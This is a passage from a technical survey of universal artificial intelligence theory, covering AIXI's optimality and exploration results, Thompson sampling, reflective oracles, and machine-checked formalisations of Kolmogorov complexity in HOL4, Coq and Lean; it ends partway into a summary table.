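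The earlier two-button example shows the difference. The left button always gives a reward of ½, while the right button always gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the second environment has a weight of 5 per cent. If the agent tries the right button once and then keeps to the better one, it has a 5 per cent chance of a value of 1 and a 95 per cent chance of 0.45, which averages 0.4775. Pressing left forever has a value of 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent never presses right. If the right button gives 1, the agent still predicts its own rewards perfectly but receives only half the reward it could have had.

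Hutter proved in 2002 that Bayes-optimal agents avoid this failure in any class of environments that has a *self-optimising* policy, because they are then self-optimising too. A policy is self-optimising in a class if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches the best achievable value along every infinite history, including histories the policy would never produce. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) restates the result.

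The condition fails for the two buttons with a fixed discount factor. If the agent has pressed only left, the best next action is left in one environment and right in the other, and nothing in the history distinguishes the two. No policy can therefore be nearly optimal in both at that point, however long the history is.

The agent's *effective horizon* is the number of future cycles that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. If this horizon grows with time, one wasted press loses a shrinking share of the total, so a policy that tests the right button once succeeds in both environments. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal agent then succeeds too, whatever positive weights it started with.

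The same happens in the much larger class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can always get back to where it started. Hutter proved that the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the optimal value in all such processes if the effective horizon grows without limit. No self-optimising policy exists for the class of all computable environments, so the theorem provides no guarantee for AIXI there.

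### A universal prior that prevents exploration

The two-button example uses a hand-picked prior of 5 per cent. Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior, which gives weight to every computable environment, can be much more misleading. For almost any policy, they construct a universal prior, called a *dogmatic prior*, that makes AIXI follow that policy.

Take any universal mixture $\xi$, any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. First define an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first action that $\pi$ would not have taken, $\nu$ pays 0 forever. This environment belongs to the class because $\xi$ is lower semicomputable and a program can check each action against $\pi$. Then define a new mixture:

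$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture is still universal, since every environment keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for the punishing environment and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. Following $\pi$ has the same value in $\xi'$ as in $\xi$. Any other action has value 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value in $\xi'$ is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon) < \varepsilon$. Therefore, if following $\pi$ has a value above $\varepsilon$ in $\xi$, the action that $\pi$ recommends is the only optimal one.

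Suppose pressing left gives a reward of 0.02, pressing right gives a reward of 1, and $\pi$ is the policy of always pressing left. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the posterior weight of the punishing environment is about 99 per cent. If the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ stays at about 0.02, AIXI never presses right, because it values doing so at 0.0099 at most.

A predictor would recover from a similarly distorted prior, but here the agent avoids the only action that would give it evidence against the false hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts that the action would have a very bad outcome.

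Leike and Hutter draw several conclusions about the Legg–Hutter score:

- For some universal priors, AIXI's score is as close as one likes to the lowest possible score, when the score uses a different universal prior.
- Any given AIXI scores nearly 0 under some universal prior for which the maximum is nearly 1.
- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum under some universal prior.

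They also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. Its universal machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a secret key to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All keys are equally likely, so every sequence of scrambled actions is equally likely whatever the agent does, and every policy is optimal. The machine depends on $m$, so the construction stops working if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

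Leike and Hutter agree that one should treat these universal machines as unnatural, but a general test for naturalness is hard to find. One could require that the new machine can run the old machine's programs with only a short translator, but the dogmatic machine meets this requirement, since with $\varepsilon=0.01$ its translator is only about seven bits long. A translator in the other direction must describe $\pi$, $\varepsilon$ and the old machine, so it is also short if $\pi$ is simple. Any such requirement also presupposes a reference machine, which may itself be unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution his method needed does not exist.

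The construction shows that the general theorems hold for bad agents as well as good ones. An AIXI whose prior makes it do nothing is Bayes optimal and Pareto optimal, has the highest score by its own measure, and correctly learns the value of doing nothing. The construction does not show that a typical universal machine produces a bad agent.

### Which agents eventually act optimally?

A more demanding standard compares the agent with one that knew the true environment $\mu$ from the start. A policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

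$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0$$

along the histories that $\pi$ itself produces, where $V_\mu^*$ is the best achievable value and $h_{<t}$ is the history before cycle $t$. The property is *strong* if the gap vanishes with probability one. It is *weak* if only the gap's average over time must vanish, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare. If the expected gap vanishes, the policy is asymptotically optimal *in mean*.

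Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter report that the proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior and works by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Some universal priors, such as the dogmatic prior, make AIXI behave terribly. Orseau's theorem shows that under every universal prior, there are computable environments in which AIXI never learns to act well.

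Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any policy could do better. They considered deterministic policies, all deterministic computable environments and computable discount functions, and proved three negative results.

No such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof starts with a world where pressing left always gives a reward of ½ and pressing right always gives 0. A run of right presses that covers a quarter of the remaining discount weight lowers the agent's value by at least ⅛, so a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must stop making such runs after some time $T$. A second world is the same, except that one such run after $T$ makes the right button give a reward of 1 from then on. The policy never makes that run, so it gets the same observations and rewards as in the first world, and its value is at most ½, whereas pressing right throughout would have a value of at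 least ¾.

No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For any computable policy, one can write an environment that runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the copy's, so the policy always gets 0. This is Putnam's diagonal argument applied to actions instead of predictions.

For some discount functions, no policy of this kind is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether computable or not. Lattimore and Hutter's example gives cycle $k$ the weight $1/(k(k+1))$, which makes the effective horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. To rule out hidden rewards, the agent would need to explore for stretches as long as its life so far, so exploration would never become a negligible share of its time.

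With a fixed discount factor, a weakly optimal policy exists. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the true one. At cycle $k$ it also starts, with probability $1/k$, a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log k$ cycles. The policy is not computable, because no program can find the first consistent environment on the list.

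Leike and Hutter's 2015 survey of optimality notions lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but the proof covers only deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that a randomised policy can achieve it in all computable environments, including random ones. A deterministic policy that explores less and less must at some point stop making long exploratory runs, and an environment can exploit that moment. A policy that explores with probability $1/t$ at time $t$ also explores less and less, but it never stops.

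The agent Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action. Sometimes it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of $m$ steps chosen to yield the most information about which environment is the true one. The more information Inq expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the step, up to a probability of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. The proof assumes that the true environment is in the class, that the agent's effective horizon stays bounded, and that the prior has finite entropy. Finite entropy means there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring falls to zero.

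The guarantee gives no useful bound on how long Inq may take to meet it. Inq decides afresh at each step whether to continue an expedition. For a ten-step expedition, the probability of continuing is at most 1/1100 at each step, so the chance of completing one through these decisions alone is below $10^{-30}$.

Asymptotic optimality also does not keep an agent out of traps. If an agent enters a state in which every action pays 0 forever, its value equals the best value achievable from there, so it counts as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes this point about strong asymptotic optimality. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) notes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because it might contain a high reward.

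### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, is a simpler way to keep exploring. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

The agent with two buttons and a 5 per cent belief that the right button gives a reward of 1 now has a 5 per cent chance, at each draw, of acting as if that belief were true. The chance that it still has not tested the right button after 100 draws is about 0.6 per cent. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs never tests it.

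Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, if the true environment has positive prior weight. Unlike Inq's guarantee, the theorem does not require a bounded horizon. The proof combines on-policy convergence with the fact that the true environment's weight does not fall to zero. The agent always has some chance of drawing any environment that remains plausible and following the best policy for it, so in learning to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, it also learns to predict the consequences of those policies. Eventually, the best policy for almost any environment it draws is nearly optimal in the true one.

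Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues construct a class of environments in which a better reward might become available at any time $k$, at the end of a two-step detour. The agent can rule out only the values of $k$ that have passed, so it tries the detour infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value in the middle of a fruitless detour is at least 0.045 below the best achievable. Fruitless detours become rarer over time, so the expected gap still vanishes.

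The paper also bounds *regret*, the undiscounted reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Regret per cycle goes to zero if the environment is *recoverable*, meaning that an agent can behave arbitrarily badly for a long time, switch to the optimal policy, and lose almost no future value. The result also requires that the discount weights be positive and decreasing, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than time. A fixed discount factor satisfies these conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy, because the agent has no more time to recover later than it had early on.

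Exploring more can reduce an agent's total reward. Suppose a slot machine has 1,001 arms, where arm 1 gives a reward of 0.999, one unknown arm gives 1 and the others give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 pulls arm 1 forever and loses 1 over 1,000 pulls, compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500. Thompson sampling is better by the standard of asymptotic optimality, but anyone with a short lifetime would prefer the Bayes-optimal agent.

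### Agents that model one another

All the positive results assume realisability, which is hard to satisfy when the environment contains another agent of the same kind.

Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their theorem assumes that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives some weight to what the other players actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes of this kind are easy to find, but several impossibility theorems suggested that no large one exists.

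The reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee also use, avoids them. It answers questions of the form "does machine $T$, given input $x$, output $\alpha$ with probability above $p$?", where $T$ may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. When a machine might run forever without an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs in some consistent way.

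Diagonal arguments fail because the oracle can answer at random. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether it will output $\alpha$ with probability above ½, then does the opposite of the answer. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be correct. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs $\alpha$ with probability exactly ½, in which case a random answer is allowed.

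Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, study the strategies that a randomised machine with such an oracle can carry out. They prove that this class contains every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, and an optimal response to the beliefs that the mixture represents. To choose between two actions, a player queries the oracle for which has the higher value, and the answer may be random if the values are equal. Players who only maximise expected reward can therefore end up in a randomised equilibrium, the only kind that exists in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

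Two convergence theorems follow. If the players know the repeated game and use the mixture as their belief about one another, then with probability one their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they do not know the game but use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to one.

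An earlier conference version, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), had already shown that a Bayes-optimal policy for the oracle's class of environments can be carried out with the oracle. But according to Wyeth and colleagues, it did not fully or correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, because it concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games. The 2025 proof also covers the Bayesian players. All the players must still share the same oracle, which is a strong form of coordination because different reflective oracles can complete the same machine's behaviour in different ways.

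### How incomputable is AIXI?

Computability theorists rank functions by how much help a program needs to compute them. Computable functions need none. The next level, $\Delta^0_2$, adds the limit-computable functions, for which a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the correct value. The level above that, $\Delta^0_3$, adds functions for which the guessing program also needs an oracle for the halting problem.

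Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit-computable, although Hutter's 2003 account described it as asymptotically computable and writers still often call it limit-computable. Only a version that accepts actions within some fixed $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit-computable, and this holds even with an infinite horizon. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that exact AIXI may be as hard as $\Delta^0_3$.

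The tolerance helps when two actions have exactly equal value. Their estimated values may keep switching order forever, so a program that always picks the higher estimate may never settle on one action. If the program switches only when the other action's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin, it will switch finitely many times and end with a nearly optimal action.

Adding exploration need not make an agent harder to compute. Lattimore proved in 2013 that BayesExp, an agent that adds phases of information-seeking to Bayes-optimal behaviour, is weakly asymptotically optimal. BayesExp relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter give a limit-computable variant that is also weakly asymptotically optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses reflective oracles to describe a limit-computable class that contains a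 grain of truth, so agents that reason about equally powerful agents need not be harder to compute than the approximate AIXI.

Hutter's AIXI*tl* is a computable agent restricted to policies whose programs have at most $l$ bits and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Hutter proved that it is superior to every other agent with the same limits, according to an ordering of agents that he defined for the purpose. Its computation time is of the order of $t\cdot2^l$. For programs of only 100 bits this is about $10^{30}$ times $t$, which makes AIXI*tl* impractical.

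### An agent inside its environment

AIXI treats its actions as inputs that reach the environment from outside, as a player's button presses reach a video game. A real agent is part of the world, and its computations follow the same laws as everything else. The obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that a hypothesis explains both. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter appear to have been the first to analyse it in detail, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*.

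Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. For example, suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, it presses right with probability 0.9, and pressing right gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses right with probability 0.1, and pressing right gives a reward of 0. When the agent considers pressing right, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9 because that press was more likely under it, so the expected reward is 0.9. An ordinary AIXI with the same two beliefs about the button would calculate 0.5, since its actions do not affect the weights.

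A second difficulty is that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in the mixture, so no hypothesis describes them correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what happens if an adversary chooses the actions. In their test environment, each reward equals the action just taken, 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero. AIXI's usual mixture always keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, because it includes the correct environment as a separate hypothesis. So the joint mixture does not dominate the usual one, and the standard convergence proof does not apply.

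Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the joint mixture is rescaled so that it loses no probability, it learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. They expect that the result does not extend to random environments, but the question is open.

The failure theorem also does not prove that joint AIXI behaves badly, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequence on which its predictions fail. Wyeth and Hutter regard an AIXI with a reflective oracle as the better approach, because its hypotheses can describe its own behaviour correctly. That agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would respond to a chance to improve itself.

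The table lists the main results with their premises. "All environments" means all the lower semicomputable ones.

| Theorem | Premises | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI is Bayes optimal and has the highest Legg–Hutter score | Bounded rewards, finitely many actions and percepts, summable discount weights; agent and score use the same mixture | A high reward in any particular environment, or a high score on another universal machine |
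| AIXI is Pareto optimal | Every environment has positive weight | Any advantage over other policies, since every policy is Pareto optimal over all environments |
| AIXI learns the value of its own policy | The true environment is in the class | Correct beliefs about actions it does not take |
| Self-optimising theorem (Hutter, 2002) | Some single policy approaches the best value on every history in every environment of the class | Success in all computable environments, where no such policy exists |
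| A dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a chosen policy (Leike and Hutter) | The policy is computable and its expected value stays above $\varepsilon$ | That a typical universal machine has this effect |
| AIXI is not weakly asymptotically optimal (Orseau, 2010) | Fixed prior; all computable environments | Failure in every environment or in narrower classes |
| No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal (Lattimore and Hutter) | Deterministic policies, deterministic computable environments, computable discounting | Impossibility for randomised policies |
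| Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal (Cohen and colleagues) | True environment in the class, finite-entropy prior, bounded horizon | A rate of learning, or the avoidance of traps |
| Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean (Leike and colleagues) | Countable class; the true environment has positive weight | Convergence with probability one, a rate of learning, or the avoidance of traps |
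| Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium (Wyeth and colleagues) | Known, computable repeated game; shared reflective oracle; beliefs given by the dominating mixture | Convergence without a shared oracle, or an equilibrium that is good for the players |
| Approximate AIXI is limit-computable (Leike and Hutter) | A fixed tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ | A way to tell when the computation has settled |
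| The joint mixture can fail to learn a trivial environment (Wyeth and Hutter) | An adversary chooses the actions; no rescaling | That joint AIXI's own actions would cause the failure |

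## How far has Kolmogorov complexity been machine-checked?

A formal theory of universal agents has to start with program length, because the universal prior weights programs by their length and the error bound for a computable source $\mu$ is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Catt and Norrish made this argument in *On the formalisation of Kolmogorov complexity* (2021), which presents the first formalisation of the subject, in HOL4. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the work as a chapter and states its long-term goal of formalising theorems about AIXI. Other researchers have since checked the basic theorems in Coq and Lean, and a Lean library now goes well beyond them.

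### The invariance theorem

The complexity of a string depends on the machine that runs the programs. Kolmogorov observed that some programming languages are optimal, meaning that no other language gives descriptions shorter by more than a constant (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025, *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*). This is the invariance theorem. Lauermann (2021), in *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory*, credits Solomonoff with proving it in 1964, before Kolmogorov and Chaitin found it independently.

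The usual proof takes three sentences. Let $V$ be any machine and $U$ a universal one, so that $U$ imitates $V$ whenever its input begins with a certain string $g$. If $p$ is the shortest program that makes $V$ print $x$, then $U$ prints $x$ when given $g$ followed by $p$. Hence

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+\ell(g).$$

If $g$ is 40 bits long and $V$ has a 100-bit program for $x$, then $U$ has a program for $x$ of at most 140 bits. The 40 bits are the same for every $x$.

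A formal proof has to settle several things that this one leaves open, including the definition of "universal". In the HOL4 version, $U$ is universal if for every computable function there is a string $g$ such that $U$, given $g$ followed by $x$, returns whatever the function returns on $x$. Catt notes that this excludes universal machines that expect their input in some other form. The definition also doesn't require $U$ itself to be computable. The theorem holds without that assumption, but comparing two universal machines in both directions requires assuming that each is computable.

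The formal statement must also specify what the constant depends on. In the invariance theorem, a single constant works for every $x$. If the constant may depend on $x$, the statement is trivial, because it holds for any two machines that can both print every string. The phrase "up to a constant" can mean either, but a proof assistant requires the order of the quantifiers to be explicit.

Finally, if $V$ has no program for $x$, either $K_V(x)$ needs a value or the theorem needs an exception. HOL4 and Coq handle this differently.

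### The same theorem in HOL4 and Coq

In lightly adapted notation, the HOL4 theorem is

$$\exists c.\ \forall U,V,i.\ \ \mathrm{univ}(U)\wedge i\in\mathrm{indexes}(V)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall x.\ K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c(U,i).$$

Here $i$ is the number of a program that computes $V$, and $c$ is a function that returns a constant for each pair of machines. The Coq theorem, from the source file *SyntheticComputability.KolmogorovComplexity.Kolmogorov gen*, is

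$$\forall u.\ \ \mathrm{univ}(u)\ \Rightarrow\ \forall v.\ \exists d.\ \forall x,y,y'.\ \ C_u(x,y)\wedge C_v(x,y')\ \Rightarrow\ y\le y'+d.$$

In HOL4, complexity is a function whose value can be infinite. If $V$ never prints $x$, the right-hand side is infinite and the inequality holds trivially. In Coq, complexity is a relation, where $C_u(x,y)$ means that $y$ is the complexity of $x$ on machine $u$. If $v$ never prints $x$, no $y'$ satisfies the relation, so the theorem does not apply to that $x$.

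The Coq version uses a relation because it is built on the assumption that every function from numbers to numbers is computable. No computable function returns the complexity of every string, so under that assumption no function does. The uncomputability theorem in Coq therefore means that there is no complexity function, whereas in HOL4 the function exists but no program computes it.

Each version also needs a theorem that a universal machine gives every string a complexity. HOL4's operation for converting a possibly infinite value to an ordinary number returns an unspecified number if the value is infinite, so without this theorem an inequality about $K_U(x)$ might be about an arbitrary number. The Coq file proves only that the complexity of $x$ cannot fail to exist. In constructive logic, this is weaker than proving that it exists, because a proof of existence has to provide the object.

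Neither theorem gives the constant as a number of bits, so a reader can't tell from them whether it is 10 or 10 million.

### Why no program computes complexity

Suppose some program computed $K$. For any number $m$, we could then search through all strings in order until we found one, $f(m)$, with complexity at least $m$. The search program and $m$ in binary together describe $f(m)$ in about $\log_2 m$ bits plus a constant. If the constant is 200 and $m$ is 1,000, this description has about 210 bits, but $f(1000)$ has complexity at least 1,000, a contradiction. The argument is a version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be named in fewer than twenty words", a twelve-word phrase that names that number.

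Each step depends on a lemma that a textbook may pass over. The search ends only if some string has complexity at least $m$. Such a string exists because there are $2^m$ strings of length $m$ but only $2^m-1$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so at least one of the strings has no program that short. The search must also be a program in the formal model of computation. Finally, the binary form of $m$ must be short, which requires defining an encoding and proving that its length grows logarithmically. Catt uses an encoding in which every bit string stands for exactly one number: the empty string is 0, the two one-bit strings are 1 and 2, and so on. Roughly a third of the 528 lines for the uncomputability theorem deal with the lengths of these encodings.

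The counting step is harder in constructive logic because it shows that the strings of a given length cannot all have shorter programs, but does not identify a string that has none. Lauermann fills this gap with *Markov's principle*, which says that a search halts if it cannot run forever. Classical mathematicians take this for granted, but it cannot be proved in Coq's logic.

Forster, Kunze and Lauermann (2022) avoid the principle in *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq*. They treat the search as a function that might not return a value and show only that it cannot fail to return one. They then derive an inequality between two particular numbers, $k\le\ell(k)+d$. Constructive logic allows the step from "it cannot be false" to "it is true" here because a calculation can decide whether such an inequality is true. The inequality fails for large $k$, which gives the contradiction.

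Forster and colleagues derive uncomputability from a stronger theorem. They call a number nonrandom if it has a program shorter than its binary form, and they show that the nonrandom numbers form what Emil Post in 1944 called a *simple set*. This means that a program can list all the nonrandom numbers, and infinitely many numbers are random, but no program can list infinitely many random numbers without including a nonrandom one. If a program could compute complexity, it could list all the random numbers, which the theorem rules out. Lauermann also checked a theorem of Martin Kummer on the minimum count of random numbers of each length. That proof does use excluded middle, the classical rule that every statement is either true or false.

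### Building a machine or assuming one

The HOL4 project builds on an existing formalisation of the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Textbooks usually describe Turing machines instead, but Catt found programs easier to write and verify in the λ-calculus. The inequality $K(x,y)\le K(y,x)+c$, for example, holds because a short program can swap the two halves of a pair, but proving it in HOL4 still requires writing that program and proving that it halts with the right output. The inequalities of this kind take up 1,751 of the project's 5,814 lines, compared with 254 for the definitions and the invariance theorem.

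The Coq project avoids all such programming with an approach called *synthetic computability*. It assumes a universal function and adds an axiom that every function definable in Coq has a code number. Defining swapping is therefore enough to show that it is computable. Forster and colleagues chose this approach because formalising a model of computation adds considerable overhead.

This convenience depends on a strong axiom. In HOL4, or in Lean with its three standard axioms, one can define a function that returns 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it does not. No program computes this function, so the axiom would be false in those systems, and adding it would make every statement provable. Coq's basic logic does not allow that definition. Lauermann reported in 2021 that nobody had yet written out a proof that the axiom is consistent with Coq, though there were good arguments that it is. Theorems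 that use the axiom cannot simply be combined with Coq libraries that assume classical logic and the axiom of choice.

The Coq developments also assume their binary encoding instead of constructing it, and the axioms for it in the online version of *SyntheticComputability.KolmogorovComplexity.Kolmogorov gen* are inconsistent. They state that numbers and bit strings correspond one to one, and that the string for $n$ has at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Coq rounds logarithms down and sets $\log_2 0$ to 0, so 0 and 1 must both have the empty string as their code. Because the correspondence is one to one, this implies 0 = 1, from which one can prove any statement.

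The undecidability theorem uses the faulty bound, but the invariance theorem doesn't. The bound is easy to repair by allowing one extra bit, as Lauermann's thesis does. Catt's encoding satisfies this weaker bound, which is still strong enough for the lemma that relies on it. So the mathematics is sound, although the kernel would accept the file with either axiom. A list of the axioms behind the undecidability theorem would include the bad one, but a person would still have to notice that it is false.

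### Prefix-free programs and the Kraft inequality

The theorems so far concern *plain* complexity, which allows any set of programs. It is unsuitable for a prior because the weights $2^{-K(x)}$ sum to infinity over all strings. A program can contain the string it outputs, so every string of $n$ bits has a plain program of at most $n+c$ bits, for some constant $c$. The $2^n$ strings of length $n$ therefore have a combined weight of at least $2^{-c}$, and this holds for every $n$.

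The remedy is to use *prefix-free* programs, none of which is the beginning of another. By the Kraft inequality, the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of such programs add up to at most 1. We can prove this by matching each program with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with that program. The program 01 gets the numbers from ¼ up to ½, an interval whose length, ¼, equals the program's weight. Two intervals can overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set don't overlap and their total length is at most 1.

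Catt formalises this argument without infinite sums by showing that, for every $n$, the programs shorter than $n$ bits have a total weight of at most 1. The HOL4 development also proves a converse, that a prefix-free code exists for any finite list of lengths that satisfies the inequality. For example, 4-bit codewords for the five vowels and 5-bit codewords for the 21 consonants would have a total weight of 31/32, so a prefix-free code with these lengths exists. The proofs of the two directions take 2,031 lines, more than any other part of the project.

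Two of the HOL4 theorems are weaker than their names suggest. One is the Kolmogorov–Kraft inequality, which Catt introduces as a bound on the sum of $2^{-K(x)}$ over all strings. The formal theorem bounds the sum over all programs that halt. The intended bound follows because different strings have different shortest programs, but the formal theorem does not include that step.

The other weaker result is a HOL4 theorem that bounds the plain complexity of a pair of strings $x$ and $y$. The bound is the complexity of $y$, plus the complexity of $x$ given $y$ and $K(y)$, plus twice the length of $y$ and a constant. The usual extra term grows only logarithmically, so for a $y$ of 1,000 bits it would be about 20 bits instead of 2,000. Catt calls the linear term ugly and leaves the sharper theorem for prefix-free complexity to future work.

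Solomonoff's theory also needs a version of the converse that works step by step. A program that approximates the prior from below keeps increasing the weights it gives to strings, and it must assign codewords without knowing later requests. The *Kraft–Chaitin theorem* guarantees that this is possible if the total weight of the requests is at most 1. Calude and Hay (2009), in *Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random*, checked the algorithm behind the theorem in Isabelle, twelve years before the HOL4 work.

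Suppose the requests are for codewords of 2, 3 and 4 bits. The algorithm first assigns 00, which leaves everything beginning with 01 or 1 free. For the second request, it takes the longest free string of at most 3 bits, 01, and extends it to 010, which leaves 011 and 1. For the third, it extends 011 to 0110. Always taking the longest suitable string ensures that no two free strings have the same length. Free strings of different lengths that are all longer than $n$ bits have a total weight below $2^{-n}$. So if at least $2^{-n}$ of the weight is still free, some free string has at most $n$ bits, and the algorithm can assign an $n$-bit codeword.

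Calude and Hay proved 102 lemmas and theorems, and found and corrected a mistake in their own argument. Their main results are that the codewords have the requested lengths and form a prefix-free set, and that later requests never change earlier codewords. These results are about finite lists, whereas the textbook theorem asserts that a prefix-free machine exists. The Isabelle proof contains no machines. The HOL4 converse also lacks a computable version, which Catt lists as future work.

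*Kraft's Inequality and Converse* (Gershuni, 2026) announced Lean proofs of both results for any finite alphabet. Gershuni wrote the proofs with extensive help from AI assistants and submitted a first part to Mathlib. Much of the discussion that followed was about how to define a code. Gershuni used a set of codewords, while Wrenna Robson pointed out that one could also define a code as the function that assigns codewords to symbols. The choice affects which theorems one can state, because a set of codewords cannot record that two symbols have the same codeword.

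### The Lean library

The largest project began with the same basic results. In *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, Milovanov (2026) announced on 23 February 2026 a Lean library with the invariance theorem, simple upper bounds, the existence of incompressible strings, and uncomputability by way of Berry's paradox. Like the HOL4 work, the library has a concrete model of computation, which it takes from Mathlib's existing theory of partial computable functions.

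By June the library had prefix-free complexity, the Kraft inequality and its converse, and semimeasures. *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, which described the library at that time, told readers not to expect the exact *coding theorem*, by which a string's prefix-free complexity equals minus the logarithm of its algorithmic probability, up to a constant. The November description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, lists selected results on monotone complexity, algorithmic probability, randomness, Shannon entropy and Solomonoff induction, among other topics. The *kolmogorov_complexity* entry (2026) in Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists three releases between 17 September and 15 November.

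The library's main reference is a textbook by Alexander Shen, Vladimir Uspensky and Nikolai Vereshchagin, *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness*. A script generates a table that matches items in the book to Lean theorems and lists those still missing. The table shows readers how much of the book is covered, but they still have to compare each formal statement with the printed one. Another script searches the code for `sorry` and checks the axioms. A companion library contains counterexamples to some printed claims.

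Most of the theorems allow an additive constant or a logarithmic error term, as the textbook does. Gregory Chaitin showed that a sound formal system can prove no statement of the form "this string has complexity above $N$" once $N$ is large enough for that system. The Lean library proves incompleteness results of this kind for any system with certain listed properties, but it does not construct a particular system of arithmetic and show that that system has them.

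Other people have begun to build on the library. *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance* (2026) uses the library's definition of conditional prefix-free complexity and its standard estimates, such as the number of strings below a given complexity, and adds its own proofs. This is some evidence that the definitions are usable, since trying to prove a new theorem with a badly chosen definition often exposes the problem.

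A separate Lean project, *IcTheory*, formalises a theory of incremental compression, in which one compresses a string in stages by finding a short "feature" and then working on what remains. The theory uses both plain and prefix-free complexity, and converting a plain program to a prefix-free one can lengthen it. For example, one can convert a 1,000-bit program by putting its length in front in a self-delimiting form, which adds about 20 bits. *IcTheory* tracks these logarithmic terms explicitly. Most of the formalisation compiles, but one theorem is incomplete because of a gap between the shortest features and the shortest prefix-free ones.

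| Project | Proof assistant | Model of computation | Theorems reached | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calude and Hay | Isabelle | None | Kraft–Chaitin algorithm on finite lists | 102 lemmas and theorems |
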